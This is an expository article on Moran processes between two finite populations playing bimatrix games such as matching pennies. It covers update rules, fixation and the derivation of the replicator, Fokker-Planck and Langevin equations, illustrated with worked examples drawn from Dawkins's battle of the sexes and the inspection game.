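# Moran processes in two finite populations that play a game against each other, and how they reach fixation

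## Games between two populations, and what changes when the populations are finite

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread when their success depends on what others do. It replaces the calculating players of classical game theory with populations whose members each carry one strategy. Strategies that earn more take up a growing share, either because their carriers have more offspring or because others imitate them. In the simplest models, everyone belongs to one population and can meet everyone else. Many conflicts are instead between two populations, such as males and females or buyers and sellers. Each side has its own options and payoffs, and a strategy that does well on one side can spread only on that side.

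A Moran process models how a trait, such as a strategy, spreads in a population of fixed, finite size. The statistician Patrick Moran introduced it in 1958 to describe how variants of a gene become more or less common in a small population. When two populations play a game against each other, chance eventually leaves each with a single strategy. Which strategies remain, and how long the process takes, depend on the game, the population sizes and exactly how individuals copy one another.

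### Two sides with separate payoffs

The standard example is the conflict over parental care that Richard Dawkins described in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Males are either faithful, accepting a long courtship and helping to raise offspring, or philanderers, who do neither. Females are either coy, and insist on a long courtship, or fast, and don't. In Dawkins's numbers, when a philanderer meets a fast female, his payoff is 15 and hers is −5.

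Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, describe a cycle of male and female strategies. When nearly all males philander and nearly all females are fast, the few coy females do better than the fast ones, who end up raising offspring alone, so coyness spreads. Once most females are coy, philanderers struggle to find mates and faithful males do better. Once most males are faithful, the effort of courtship serves little purpose, so fast females take over again and philanderers return.

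Senders and receivers of information can go through the same cycle. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models disinformation as a game in which a sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver either believes the report or doesn't. The sender gains if the receiver ends up with the wrong result, and the receiver gains if it ends up with the right one. When most receivers believe, senders do better by lying. Receivers then do better by disbelieving, which makes honesty the better way to mislead them. Once most senders are honest, receivers do better by believing again.

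Investors and trustees are a third pair, with a more lopsided conflict. An investor decides whether to hand over money, and a trustee who receives it decides whether to share the proceeds. Trustees earn more by keeping the proceeds, so investors do best to hold on to their money.

All of these are bimatrix games: two-player games in which the two sides have separate payoff tables. With two strategies on each side, here A and B, both tables fit into one grid. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the member of the first population, the second number the payoff to its opponent. The game that recurs most often below is matching pennies:

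| Matching pennies | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **First plays B** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The first population gains when the strategies match, and the second gains when they differ. If A stands for philanderers in the first population and fast females in the second, this is Dawkins's conflict without its specific payoff values. If A stands for liars in the first and believers in the second, it is the coin-toss game.

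Biologists call this game Dawkins's "Battle of the Sexes", but *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) notes that economists use that name for a coordination game, which behaves in nearly the opposite way.

### Nash equilibria, and three kinds of game

A strategy is a best reply to the other side's strategy if no alternative earns more against it. Two strategies, one for each side, form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing alone. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call the equilibrium strict if each strategy is the only best reply to the other. In a pure equilibrium each side plays one strategy. In a mixed equilibrium at least one side randomises between A and B. In a population nobody has to randomise, because the probability of A becomes the share of members who carry A. This share is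 x in the first population and y in the second.

A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a side that uses both strategies must earn the same from each. (If one earned more, using the other at all would be a mistake.)

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell of the table the losing side would gain by switching. An A-player in the first population meets an A-player from the second with probability y and a B-player with probability 1 − y, so it earns y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average. A B-player in the first population earns 1 − 2y. The two payoffs are equal only at y = 1/2, and the same calculation for the second population gives x = 1/2, so the mixed equilibrium is x = y = 1/2.

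Each population's payoffs determine the other population's equilibrium mixture. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) studies another cyclic game, in which citizens may commit a crime and inspectors may check on them. Suppose an inspection costs 1, a successful one earns a reward of 4, a crime brings in 1, and the penalty for being caught is 5. Inspectors are indifferent when a quarter of citizens are criminals (1/4 × 4 = 1), and citizens are indifferent when a fifth of inspectors inspect (1/5 × 5 = 1). Doubling the penalty reduces the equilibrium share of inspectors who inspect to a tenth and leaves the equilibrium crime rate unchanged.

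The type of game between two populations depends on which strategy is better for each population against A, and which is better against B. Ignoring ties, a population can do best by matching its opponents, by mismatching them, by always playing A or by always playing B, which gives sixteen combinations for two populations. In two of these, one population does best by matching and the other by mismatching, which produces the cycle of matching pennies. In two others, both do best by matching or both by mismatching, which makes it a coordination game. One example is the economists' Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one would rather go to A and the other to B.

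| Coordination game | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria here. There is also a mixed equilibrium at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, but it lies on the boundary between the basins of attraction of the two pure equilibria, so after a small push away from it the populations generally move towards one of them.

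In the remaining twelve combinations at least one population has a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the other side does. In the next table A always earns the first population 1 and B always earns it 0, while the second population wants to match:

| Game with a dominant strategy | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **First plays B** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

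The first population should play A, the second should reply with A, and (A, A) is the only equilibrium. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, lists the same three types and adds a group of degenerate games with ties. The game between investors and trustees belongs to this group because a trustee who receives no money gets the same payoff whether it is honest or not. Once investors stop investing, selection no longer acts on trustees.

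### The Moran process in one population

The effect of chance is easier to see in a single population of N individuals of two types. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random member of the population. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, compare this to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger fields. If three individuals out of ten have fitness 2 and the other seven have fitness 1, the fitter type covers 6/13 of the wheel, or 46%, although it makes up only 30% of the population. The fitter type will probably grow in number, but it may decline by chance.

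Without mutation, a type never returns once its last member disappears, because there is nobody left to copy. Fixation is the state in which only one type is left. From any mixed state there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the next several changes all go the same way until one type is gone. The process keeps getting new opportunities for such a run, so one eventually happens, though it can take an extremely long time. Fixation therefore occurs with probability 1 and in finite time, as *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) states.

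Under neutral evolution, all individuals are equally fit. After enough time, everyone alive descends from a single member of the original population. Because all individuals are equally fit, each of the N original members has the same chance, 1/N, of being that ancestor. A type with i members at the start therefore reaches fixation with probability i/N, which is 1% for a single mutant in a population of 100.

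The benchmark for selection is 1/N, the chance that a single neutral mutant takes over a population of size N. If the mutant instead has constant fitness r and everyone else has fitness 1, that chance is (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N), a formula that Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) use for comparison in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*. In a population of 100, a mutant that is 10% fitter than the others takes over about 9% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

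Constant fitness suits a gene that makes its carrier a little hardier. It doesn't suit a game, where a strategy's success depends on who else is around. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, let fitness depend on payoffs through the formula

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff.

The selection strength w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 payoffs have no effect and evolution is neutral, and at w = 1 fitness equals the payoff. Fitness can't be negative, so negative payoffs limit how large w can be. In matching pennies a loser has fitness 1 − 2w, so w can be at most 1/2.

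Nowak and colleagues applied this to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose over many rounds whether to cooperate or defect. In an infinite population of players who always defect, tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) cannot spread when it is rare. In finite populations of intermediate size, a single tit-for-tat player takes over with a probability above 1/N for a wide range of payoffs.

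Taylor and colleagues found that population size can reverse the direction of selection. In one of their examples, A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A earns more than B against either opponent, so it wins in an infinite population. But selection favours B in populations of 21 or fewer, because individuals don't play against themselves. In a population of one A-player and one B-player, the A-player meets only B and gets 1.02, while the B-player meets only A and gets 3.

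That effect disappears when there are two populations. Every opponent is in the other population, so members of the same population face the same mix of opponents whichever strategy they use. The average payoffs in a finite bimatrix game are the same as in an infinite one. Finite size adds demographic noise, the random change in strategy shares that comes from having a limited number of members.

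### What an infinite population leaves out

The older way to study these games, the replicator equation, treats x and y as smooth quantities that change at definite rates. As Hofbauer and Sigmund note, this requires either an infinitely large population or an average over many populations. The equation also rules out fixation from a mixed state, because a strategy shrinks at a rate proportional to its remaining share. A losing strategy might fall from a half to a quarter to an eighth, and keep halving forever without reaching zero. In a population of 100, seven halvings from one half would leave 0.4 of an individual. A real population has a whole number of carriers, so that number can reach zero and the strategy can disappear.

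When a game has a dominant strategy, the replicator equation differs only mildly from the finite model, since it at least heads towards the state that a large population will most likely reach. The difference is drastic in matching pennies. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in bimatrix games the replicator equation settles only at strict equilibria, and matching pennies has none, so the strategy shares circle the mixed equilibrium forever. Vieira and Fontanari contrast these permanent oscillations with their finite model, in which every run ends with one strategy left in each population. Ishikawa and Fontanari also conclude, for a game between inspectors and citizens, that the mixed equilibrium is never the long-term outcome in a finite population.

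### The square of states

If two populations each have N members and two strategies, x = i/N and y = j/N fully describe their state, where i and j are the numbers of members that carry A in the first and second populations. The state is a point (x, y) in the unit square, and because the populations are finite, it must lie on a grid. For N = 100 the grid has 10,201 points, of which 9,801 are in the interior, where both strategies are present in each population.

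On an edge of the square, one population is fixed and the other may still be mixed, while at a corner both are fixed. Without mutation, a state on an edge can move only along that edge, and a state at a corner can't move. Every run without mutation therefore spends some time in the interior, then usually moves along one edge, and ends at a corner. Ohtsuki (2010), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of bimatrix games*, studied the Moran process for bimatrix games with mutation, which lets lost strategies come back.

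The three games differ in where selection pushes the point. In the coordination game it pushes towards the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the starting point largely decides which. In the game with a dominant strategy it pushes towards (1, 1) from everywhere. In matching pennies it pushes the point clockwise around the centre (1/2, 1/2). x rises while y is above 1/2, and y falls while x is above 1/2. The clockwise motion continues along the edges, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back, and selection alone would never stop it.

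Chance eventually stops the cycling, and the outcome depends on which population fixes first. Suppose all males have become philanderers, so that x = 1. From then on, coy females have fitness 1 and fast females 1 − 2w, so the female population follows Moran's original process with constant fitness. With w = 0.1, coy females are 25% fitter and will almost certainly take over unless they are already very rare. The run then ends at (1, 0), where the males lose every encounter.

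## One update step of the two-population process

To turn the square of states into a random process, a model needs a rule for moving from one grid point to the next. In the Moran process, one step from the state (i, j) consists of three random draws:

1. Pick one of the two populations, each with probability 1/2.
2. Pick a parent from that population, with probability proportional to fitness, and copy it.
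3. Pick a member of the same population, this time with equal chances for everyone, and replace it with the copy.

Repeating these draws gives a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. From (i, j), the chain can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring grid points by adding or removing one A-player in one population. Two populations of 10 have 121 possible states, and a single step can lead to at most five of them.

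### Payoffs and fitness

The fitnesses in the second draw come from the game. Since every opponent is in the other population, the chance of meeting an A-player is y for everyone in the first population and x for everyone in the second. In matching pennies the average payoffs are:

| Matching pennies | A-player earns | B-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| **First population** | 2y − 1 | 1 − 2y |
| **Second population** | 1 − 2x | 2x − 1 |

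In any other bimatrix game, a strategy in the first population earns y times its payoff against A plus (1 − y) times its payoff against B.

Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, point out that the same holds for any number of populations, as long as each plays only against the others. They give every individual its average payoff to keep the mathematics manageable, and the Moran probabilities below also use average payoffs. Vieira and Fontanari instead let each individual play a single opponent before it updates, so two liars can earn different payoffs in the same step.

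A population's own make-up matters only through its mean payoff. In matching pennies, the mean payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1) for the first population and −(2x − 1)(2y − 1) for the second, because one side wins what the other loses. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, as in a single population, so mean fitness is 1 − w + w × mean payoff.

### The four transition probabilities

The first population gains an A-player if the step falls in that population, the parent carries A and the copy replaces a B-player. The step falls in the first population with probability 1/2. The parent carries A with probability x × (fitness of A) / (mean fitness), and the copy replaces a random member, who carries B with probability 1 − x. Multiplying these three probabilities gives the first line below, and the same reasoning gives the other three lines. Here fA, fB and f are the fitness of A, the fitness of B and the mean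 fitness in the first population, and gA, gB and g are the same quantities in the second.

- i rises by one: ½ × (fA / f) × x(1 − x)
- i falls by one: ½ × (fB / f) × x(1 − x)
- j rises by one: ½ × (gA / g) × y(1 − y)
- j falls by one: ½ × (gB / g) × y(1 − y)

With the remaining probability, the copy replaces somebody who already had the same strategy, and the state stays the same.

Dividing the first line by the second gives fA / fB. So when the first population changes, the odds that it gains an A-player rather than loses one are fA to fB. Mean fitness and the factor x(1 − x) affect only how often the population changes.

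Papers put different constants in front of these probabilities. Cremer and colleagues leave out the ½, so their process runs twice as fast. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, includes it, but only to make the Moran process comparable with other rules. Papers also differ on whether a copy may replace its own parent. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, allow it, as the formulas above do. Forbidding it would multiply all four probabilities by N/(N − 1). When the two populations are equally large, these constants change the number of steps the process takes but not which strategies survive.

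### A step with ten males and ten females

This example uses Dawkins's males and females with the payoffs of matching pennies. A stands for philandering in males and for being fast in females. There are ten of each sex, including six philanderers and seven fast females, so x = 0.6 and y = 0.7. Selection strength is w = 0.3.

| | Philanderers (6) | Faithful males (4) | Fast females (7) | Coy females (3) |
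|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Fitness** | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The six philanderers have a total fitness of 6 × 0.82 = 4.92, and all ten males together have 7.24, so a philanderer is chosen to reproduce with probability 4.92/7.24 ≈ 0.68. Four of the ten males are faithful, so the probability that a philanderer is copied and the copy replaces a faithful male is 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.272. The step takes place among the males only half the time, so the number of philanderers rises with probability 0.136.

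It falls with probability 0.096. Among the females, the number of fast ones rises with probability 0.099 and falls with probability 0.118. The probabilities of the four moves add up to 0.45, so nothing changes with probability 0.55.

Under neutral evolution, the two moves among the males would each have probability 0.12, and the two among the females 0.105. Selection changes these probabilities only slightly. On average, a step adds 0.04 philanderers and removes 0.02 fast females, which moves the state clockwise around the centre of the square.

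Each step replaces one of 20 individuals, so a generation takes 20 steps. If the probabilities stayed at their current values, selection would add 0.8 philanderers per generation, while chance would typically shift their number by about two in either direction. In populations this small, chance therefore has a larger effect than selection over one generation.

### Other rules for copying

The Moran process suits reproduction, where fitter animals leave more offspring without needing any information about others. It is harder to defend as a model of imitation. Traulsen and colleagues object that it requires perfect information about the whole population, since a strategy's chance of spreading depends on the mean fitness. They proposed the local update as an alternative. A random individual compares its payoff with that of another random member of its population, and switches to the other's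 strategy with a probability that increases linearly with the payoff difference.

The Fermi rule also compares two individuals, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve borrowed from statistical physics, in which w acts as an inverse temperature. Claussen (2008), in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, motivates the curve on the grounds that the game may be only one of many contributions to reproductive success, and the others act like random thermal noise.

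Both are pairwise comparison rules, and under both an individual sometimes copies somebody who earns less. As w grows, such mistakes become rarer under the Fermi rule, until even a tiny payoff advantage decides the outcome. (Vieira and Fontanari use a stricter rule, in which individuals copy only those who earn more.)

The linearised Moran process approximates the Moran process under weak selection. The Moran ratio fA / f equals 1 + w × (payoff of A − mean payoff) / f. When w is small, f is close to 1, and replacing f with 1 on the right-hand side gives the linearised version.

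Under all four rules, the probability that the first population gains an A-player is Φ × x(1 − x), and the rules differ only in Φ. In the table, a and b are the payoffs of an A-player and a B-player in that population, m is its mean payoff, and d is the largest possible payoff difference, which is 2 in matching pennies. Swapping a and b gives Φ for losing an A-player.

| Rule | Φ | Payoffs it uses | Values of w allowed in matching pennies | Effect of doubling all payoffs |
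|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran | ½ (1 − w + wa) / (1 − w + wm) | The copied individual's and the population mean | Up to ½ | Stronger selection: w = 0.3 acts like 0.46 |
| Linearised Moran | ½ (1 + w(a − m)) | The copied individual's and the population mean | Up to ½ | Same as doubling w |
| Local update | ½ (1 + w(a − b)/d) | Those of two individuals | Up to 1 | None |
| Fermi | 1 / (1 + e^(−w(a − b))) | Those of two individuals | Any positive value | Same as doubling w |

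At w = 0, where payoffs don't matter, Φ is ½ under all four rules, so they run at the same speed. In the Moran process, the ½ is the chance that a step falls in the first population, while in the pairwise rules it is the chance of copying someone with an equal payoff. A pairwise rule that also picked one population per step would run at half the speed.

The pairwise rules are "local" in that two individuals compare payoffs, but as Claussen notes in the 2008 tutorial, those payoffs usually still come from playing against everyone.

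In the example with ten males and ten females, the number of philanderers rises in a single step with probability 0.136 under the Moran rule, 0.132 under its linearised version and 0.134 under the other two rules. The average gain per step differs more, at 0.040 philanderers under the Moran rule and 0.029 under each of the other three.

The whole difference comes from dividing by mean fitness, since 0.029 / 0.724 = 0.040. The females' mean fitness is only 0.676, so this speeds up selection by 48% among them, compared with 38% among the males. Under the Moran rule, but not the other three, the population with the lower mean fitness responds more strongly to payoff differences. This effect looks negligible in one step, but Claussen found in 2007 that linearising the Moran process is enough to remove its distinctive long-run behaviour in matching pennies.

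### What happens when payoffs change scale

Payoffs are often somewhat arbitrary numbers, so it matters whether changing their units affects the evolution. Traulsen and colleagues point out that it doesn't under the local update, because d grows in the same proportion as the payoff difference.

Under the Fermi rule, only the product of the selection strength w and the payoffs matters, so multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying w by it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses this property to build a baseline for games between language models.

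In the Moran process, w and the payoffs matter only through the product of the payoffs and the ratio w/(1 − w). At w = 0.3 the ratio is 3/7, so doubling the payoffs has the same effect as raising the ratio to 6/7, or w to 6/13 (about 0.46). One can also absorb w into the payoffs. For example, matching pennies at w = 0.3 is the same process as a game at w = 1 in which winners earn 1 and losers 0.4.

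Adding a constant to every payoff does not affect the pairwise rules or the linearised Moran process, which use only payoff differences. It does affect the Moran process, because raising every payoff makes a given payoff difference smaller relative to fitness. If winners earned 2 and losers 0 in matching pennies, w = 0.3 would have the same effect as w = 0.23 in the original game.

Doubling every fitness leaves the Moran probabilities unchanged, because the factor cancels in fA / f. But doubling the payoffs doesn't double fitness, because the background 1 − w stays the same. Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019), in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, find the corresponding pattern in infinite populations. If growth is relative to mean fitness, multiplying all fitnesses by a constant changes nothing, but adding a constant can even change the direction of evolution.

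The two populations can use the same scale for payoff differences or separate ones. Ishikawa and Fontanari divide all payoff differences by a single number, the largest gain from switching in either population. In the inspection game with an inspection cost of 1, a reward of 4, a crime gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, that number is 4, which is what a punished criminal would have gained by obeying the law. Raising the penalty to 10 raises this number to 9. An inspector who didn't inspect, and who compares payoffs with a colleague who caught a criminal, then switches with probability 3/9 instead of 3/4. The inspectors now adapt less than half as fast, even though their payoffs haven't changed.

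### The limit on selection strength

If the lowest payoff in a game is negative, say −L, an individual that receives it has fitness 1 − w − wL, so w can be at most 1/(1 + L). This limit is 1/2 in matching pennies and 1/6 with Dawkins's original payoffs, the lowest of which is −5. Above the limit, some transition probabilities would be negative in some states. The range from 0 to 1 often given for w in the Moran process is therefore valid only for games without negative payoffs.

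Adding 1 to every payoff in matching pennies removes the negative payoffs, so w can go up to 1. This doesn't allow stronger selection, though, because w = 1 in the shifted game gives the same process as w = 1/2 in the original.

Traulsen and Hauert describe a better way to avoid the limit on w, which is to define fitness as e^(w × payoff). This is positive for every payoff, so w can take any positive value. The choice of fitness function hardly matters when selection is weak. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) shows, for games within one population, that changing the fitness function under weak selection has the same effect on the chance and time of fixation as multiplying selection strength by a constant.

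With exponential fitness, the Moran process is also close to the Fermi rule. Under both, the odds that the next change in a population adds an A-player instead of a B-player are e^(w(a − b)) to 1. A strategy therefore has the same chance of taking over under both rules as long as the other population doesn't change. The timing of changes differs, because under the Moran rule it depends on mean fitness. This matters when both populations are changing, since the composition of each affects the payoffs in the other.

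### Unequal sizes and simultaneous updates

The two population sizes, N₁ and N₂, are rarely equal, and the simplest adjustment is to replace the probability of 1/2 in the first draw. Veller and colleagues, who study hosts and parasites among other pairs, pick a population with probability proportional to its size divided by its generation time. With 10 hosts, 30 parasites and equal generation times, the parasites are picked in three steps out of four, so every individual is equally likely to die, and a generation takes 40 steps. With a probability of 1/2, each host would be replaced three times as often as each parasite. If the parasites' generation time were half as long, they would be picked in six steps out of seven.

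Veller and colleagues also give each population its own selection strength. They write fitness as 1 + w × payoff instead of 1 − w + w × payoff, so their w = 0.43 corresponds to w = 0.3 here.

Other models update both populations in every step, so the state can also move diagonally on the grid. Veller and Hayward assume that the two changes are independent given the current state, so the probability of a combined move is the product of the separate probabilities. In the example with ten males and ten females, both sexes would change in 20% of steps, exactly one in 50% and neither in 30%. The average movement per step is twice what it was when only one population updated.

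The assumption that the two populations update independently fails in the inspection game of Ishikawa and Fontanari. A citizen and an inspector play each other, and each then considers copying their counterpart in a second pair that has also just played. Suppose the first pair is a law-abiding citizen and an inspector who inspects, and the second is a criminal and an inspector who doesn't. Both members of the second pair get higher payoffs than their counterparts, so the citizen may turn to crime and the first inspector may stop inspecting in the same step. The payoffs rule out every other double switch, so the only diagonal move in this model is one more criminal and one fewer inspector who inspects.

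Updating one individual from each side per step also makes the smaller population evolve faster. With 100 citizens and 10 inspectors, each inspector gets ten times as many chances to switch as each citizen.

### Why the edges trap the process

All four Moran probabilities have a factor of either x(1 − x) or y(1 − y). When every male is a philanderer, x(1 − x) is zero, so both moves among the males have probability zero from then on. The same factors appear under the local update and the Fermi rule, so those processes also cannot leave an edge once they reach it.

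Veller and Hayward give two conditions that together guarantee fixation. A strategy that has disappeared must stay absent, so the corners are permanent. Any strategy still present must have some chance of growing in the next step, however badly it is doing, so no mixed state can last forever. The Moran process satisfies both conditions as long as every fitness is positive.

The first condition excludes models in which players work out their own best reply, because such players could bring back a strategy that nobody uses.

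In the example, the female population could become entirely fast if the number of fast females rose in three steps in a row. Selection works against this, and the three moves have probabilities 0.099, 0.077 and 0.044, so the chance that it happens in the next three steps is about 1 in 3,000. The population can also become entirely fast by many longer routes.

If all ten females are fast while the males are still mixed, philanderers have fitness 1 and faithful males 0.4. Each change among the males is then 2.5 times as likely to add a philanderer as to remove one, so the process will probably stop at (10, 10).

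## From the random process to the replicator equations

Two populations of 1,000 have about a million possible states, and one generation takes 2,000 steps. At that size, the overall motion of the state is more informative than individual births and deaths. Traulsen and colleagues derived this motion for one population from the transition probabilities by letting the population size N grow. The same method works for two populations with N members each.

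### A smooth version of the grid

Let P(i, j) be the probability that the process is in state (i, j) after some number of steps. Let T₁⁺ and T₁⁻ be the probabilities that i rises or falls by one in the next step, and T₂⁺ and T₂⁻ the same probabilities for j. During a step, probability flows into (i, j) from its four neighbours and out of it to the same neighbours. The change in P(i, j) is the sum of three parts:

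- inflow through changes in the first population: T₁⁺(i−1, j) P(i−1, j) + T₁⁻(i+1, j) P(i+1, j)
- inflow through changes in the second population: T₂⁺(i, j−1) P(i, j−1) + T₂⁻(i, j+1) P(i, j+1)
- minus the outflow: (T₁⁺ + T₁⁻ + T₂⁺ + T₂⁻) P(i, j), with all four probabilities taken at (i, j)

This is the master equation. It is exact, but it is really a system with one equation for every state.

Neighbouring states differ by only 1/N in x or y. When N is large, one can therefore treat the probability as a smooth density ρ(x, y) and use a Taylor expansion for the neighbours. For any smooth function F,

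F(x − 1/N) ≈ F(x) − F′(x)/N + F″(x)/(2N²).

For the moves that raise i, the inflow is F = T₁⁺ρ at x − 1/N and the outflow is F at x, so their difference is −F′/N + F″/(2N²) to second order in 1/N. For the moves that lower i, F is T₁⁻ρ and the inflow comes from x + 1/N, which changes the sign of the first term only. The sum therefore contains the first derivative of (T₁⁺ − T₁⁻)ρ and the second derivative of (T₁⁺ + T₁⁻)ρ.

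If t counts generations, a step lasts 1/(2N). Multiplying everything by 2N gives the Fokker-Planck equation:

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(D₁ρ)/∂x − ∂(D₂ρ)/∂y + ½ ∂²(S₁ρ)/∂x² + ½ ∂²(S₂ρ)/∂y²

Here D₁ = 2(T₁⁺ − T₁⁻) and S₁ = (2/N)(T₁⁺ + T₁⁻), and D₂ and S₂ are the same expressions for the second population. D₁ and D₂ move the cloud of probability across the square, while S₁ and S₂ spread it out. (The expansion drops terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/N², and one larger term that arises because time also moves in discrete steps. In the example with ten males and ten females, that term would change the variance of a step by less than 1%.)

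The equation has no mixed derivative ∂²/∂x∂y, so its diffusion matrix is diagonal. A mixed term would come from steps that change i and j together, but a Moran step changes only one population. The inspection game of Ishikawa and Fontanari has a mixed term because it includes such steps.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) showed in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* that mixed terms also arise when one population has several strategies. Every copy that adds a carrier of one strategy removes a carrier of another. If three strategies are equally common and chance raises the share of one, the shares of the other two each fall by half as much on average.

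### Noise in a single run

The Fokker-Planck equation describes the spread of many runs. The corresponding description of one run is a pair of Langevin equations, which are differential equations with a random term:

dx/dt = D₁ + √S₁ ξ₁
dy/dt = D₂ + √S₂ ξ₂

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent white noise. Over a short time Δt, x changes by D₁Δt plus a normally distributed random amount with variance S₁Δt, with D₁ and S₁ evaluated at the state before the change (the Itô convention). Independence of ξ₁ and ξ₂ is the counterpart of the missing mixed derivative.

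Under the Moran rule, S₁ = x(1 − x)(fA + fB)/(Nf). The factor x(1 − x) makes the noise vanish when the first population is fixed, so the state still cannot leave an edge once it gets there. Traulsen and colleagues call the simpler choice of constant noise problematic because it would push the state out of the square. Under the local update, the payoffs cancel and S₁ = 2x(1 − x)/N.

S₁ is a variance, so the typical size of the noise is √S₁, which falls as 1/√N. D₁ doesn't depend on N. The table compares D₁ and √S₁ at different population sizes for the example above, with x = 0.6, y = 0.7 and w = 0.3 under the Moran rule.

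| Members of each population | Change in x from selection in one generation | Typical change in x from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.0022 |

At this state, selection and chance are equally strong over one generation when N is about 73. As N goes to infinity, the effect of chance vanishes, leaving dx/dt = D₁ and dy/dt = D₂.

### Standard and adjusted equations

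The deterministic equation depends on the update rule. Under the Moran rule T₁⁺ − T₁⁻ is ½ x(1 − x)(fA − fB)/f, and fA − fB is w(a − b), where a and b are again the payoffs of an A-player and a B-player in the first population and m is its mean payoff. Therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × w(a − b) / (1 − w + wm).

This is the adjusted replicator equation, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1982. Since (1 − x)(a − b) equals a − m, the growth rate of A is proportional to its payoff advantage over the population mean, divided by mean fitness.

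Under the local update, the same calculation gives

dx/dt = (2w/d) × x(1 − x)(a − b).

This is the standard replicator equation, apart from the constant 2w/d, which only sets the unit of time. The linearised Moran process also leads to this equation because it doesn't divide by mean fitness. Claussen also lists the equation for the Fermi rule, dx/dt = 2x(1 − x) tanh(w(a − b)/2), which is almost the same as the standard one when w is small.

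In matching pennies a − b is 2(2y − 1) in the first population and −2(2x − 1) in the second, and the largest payoff difference d is 2. This gives:

| | Standard equations | Adjusted equations |
|---|---|---|
| **dx/dt** | 2w x(1 − x)(2y − 1) | 2w x(1 − x)(2y − 1) / [1 − w + w(2x − 1)(2y − 1)] |
| **dy/dt** | −2w y(1 − y)(2x − 1) | −2w y(1 − y)(2x − 1) / [1 − w − w(2x − 1)(2y − 1)] |

(Claussen's tutorial prints the adjusted pair with both signs reversed. With those signs the state would cycle the other way round and move outwards, so it is worth checking them against the payoffs.)

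Maynard Smith asked which of the two forms describes evolution better. Traulsen and colleagues answer that it depends entirely on how individuals reproduce or copy one another.

### Why dividing by mean fitness matters with two populations

In one population with two strategies, the state is a single number x, which can only rise or fall. Mean fitness is positive, so dividing by it changes the speed of x but not its direction. The equations with and without this division therefore have the same resting points, and the same ones are stable.

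Traulsen and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation costs 0.5 and gives the partner 1, with 0.5 added to all payoffs to keep them nonnegative. With w = 0.9 and 10% defectors at the start, defectors make up half the population after 7.3 units of time under the standard equation and 4.3 under the adjusted one, where a unit is N steps. Defection takes over under both equations. The two equations also lead to the same outcome when one population has more than two strategies, because the adjusted equation divides every strategy's growth rate by the same mean fitness.

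With two populations, each population's rate of change is divided by its own mean fitness. William Sandholm (2011) points out in the survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that this can change the two populations' speeds by different factors, which also changes the direction of motion. In the example at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, dividing by mean fitness speeds up the rise in x by 38% and the fall in y by 48%, so the state moves in a slightly different direction.

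That difference always bends the path towards the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, the winning population moves away from an even mixture of strategies, and the losing one moves towards it. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, for instance, the males have the higher average payoff and philanderers become even more common, while the share of fast females falls from 70%. The losing population has the lower mean fitness and so responds faster, which slightly strengthens the inward movement relative to the outward one.

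### H as a constant and as a Lyapunov function

The quantity H = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y) makes this precise. It is −1/16 at the mixed equilibrium, its lowest value, and rises to zero at the edges. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (2x − 1) y(1 − y) dx/dt + (2y − 1) x(1 − x) dy/dt.

Substituting the standard equations gives 2w x(1 − x) y(1 − y)(2x − 1)(2y − 1) for the first term and its negative for the second. H is therefore constant, and the state stays on the closed curve where it started. Starting from x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, where H is −0.0504, both shares oscillate between 0.28 and 0.72 forever.

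The shares also average exactly 1/2 over each cycle. The standard equation for y implies that ln(y/(1 − y)) changes at the rate −2w(2x − 1). Since y returns to its starting value after a full cycle, the total change is zero, so x must average 1/2. The same argument, applied to the equation for x, shows that y averages 1/2.

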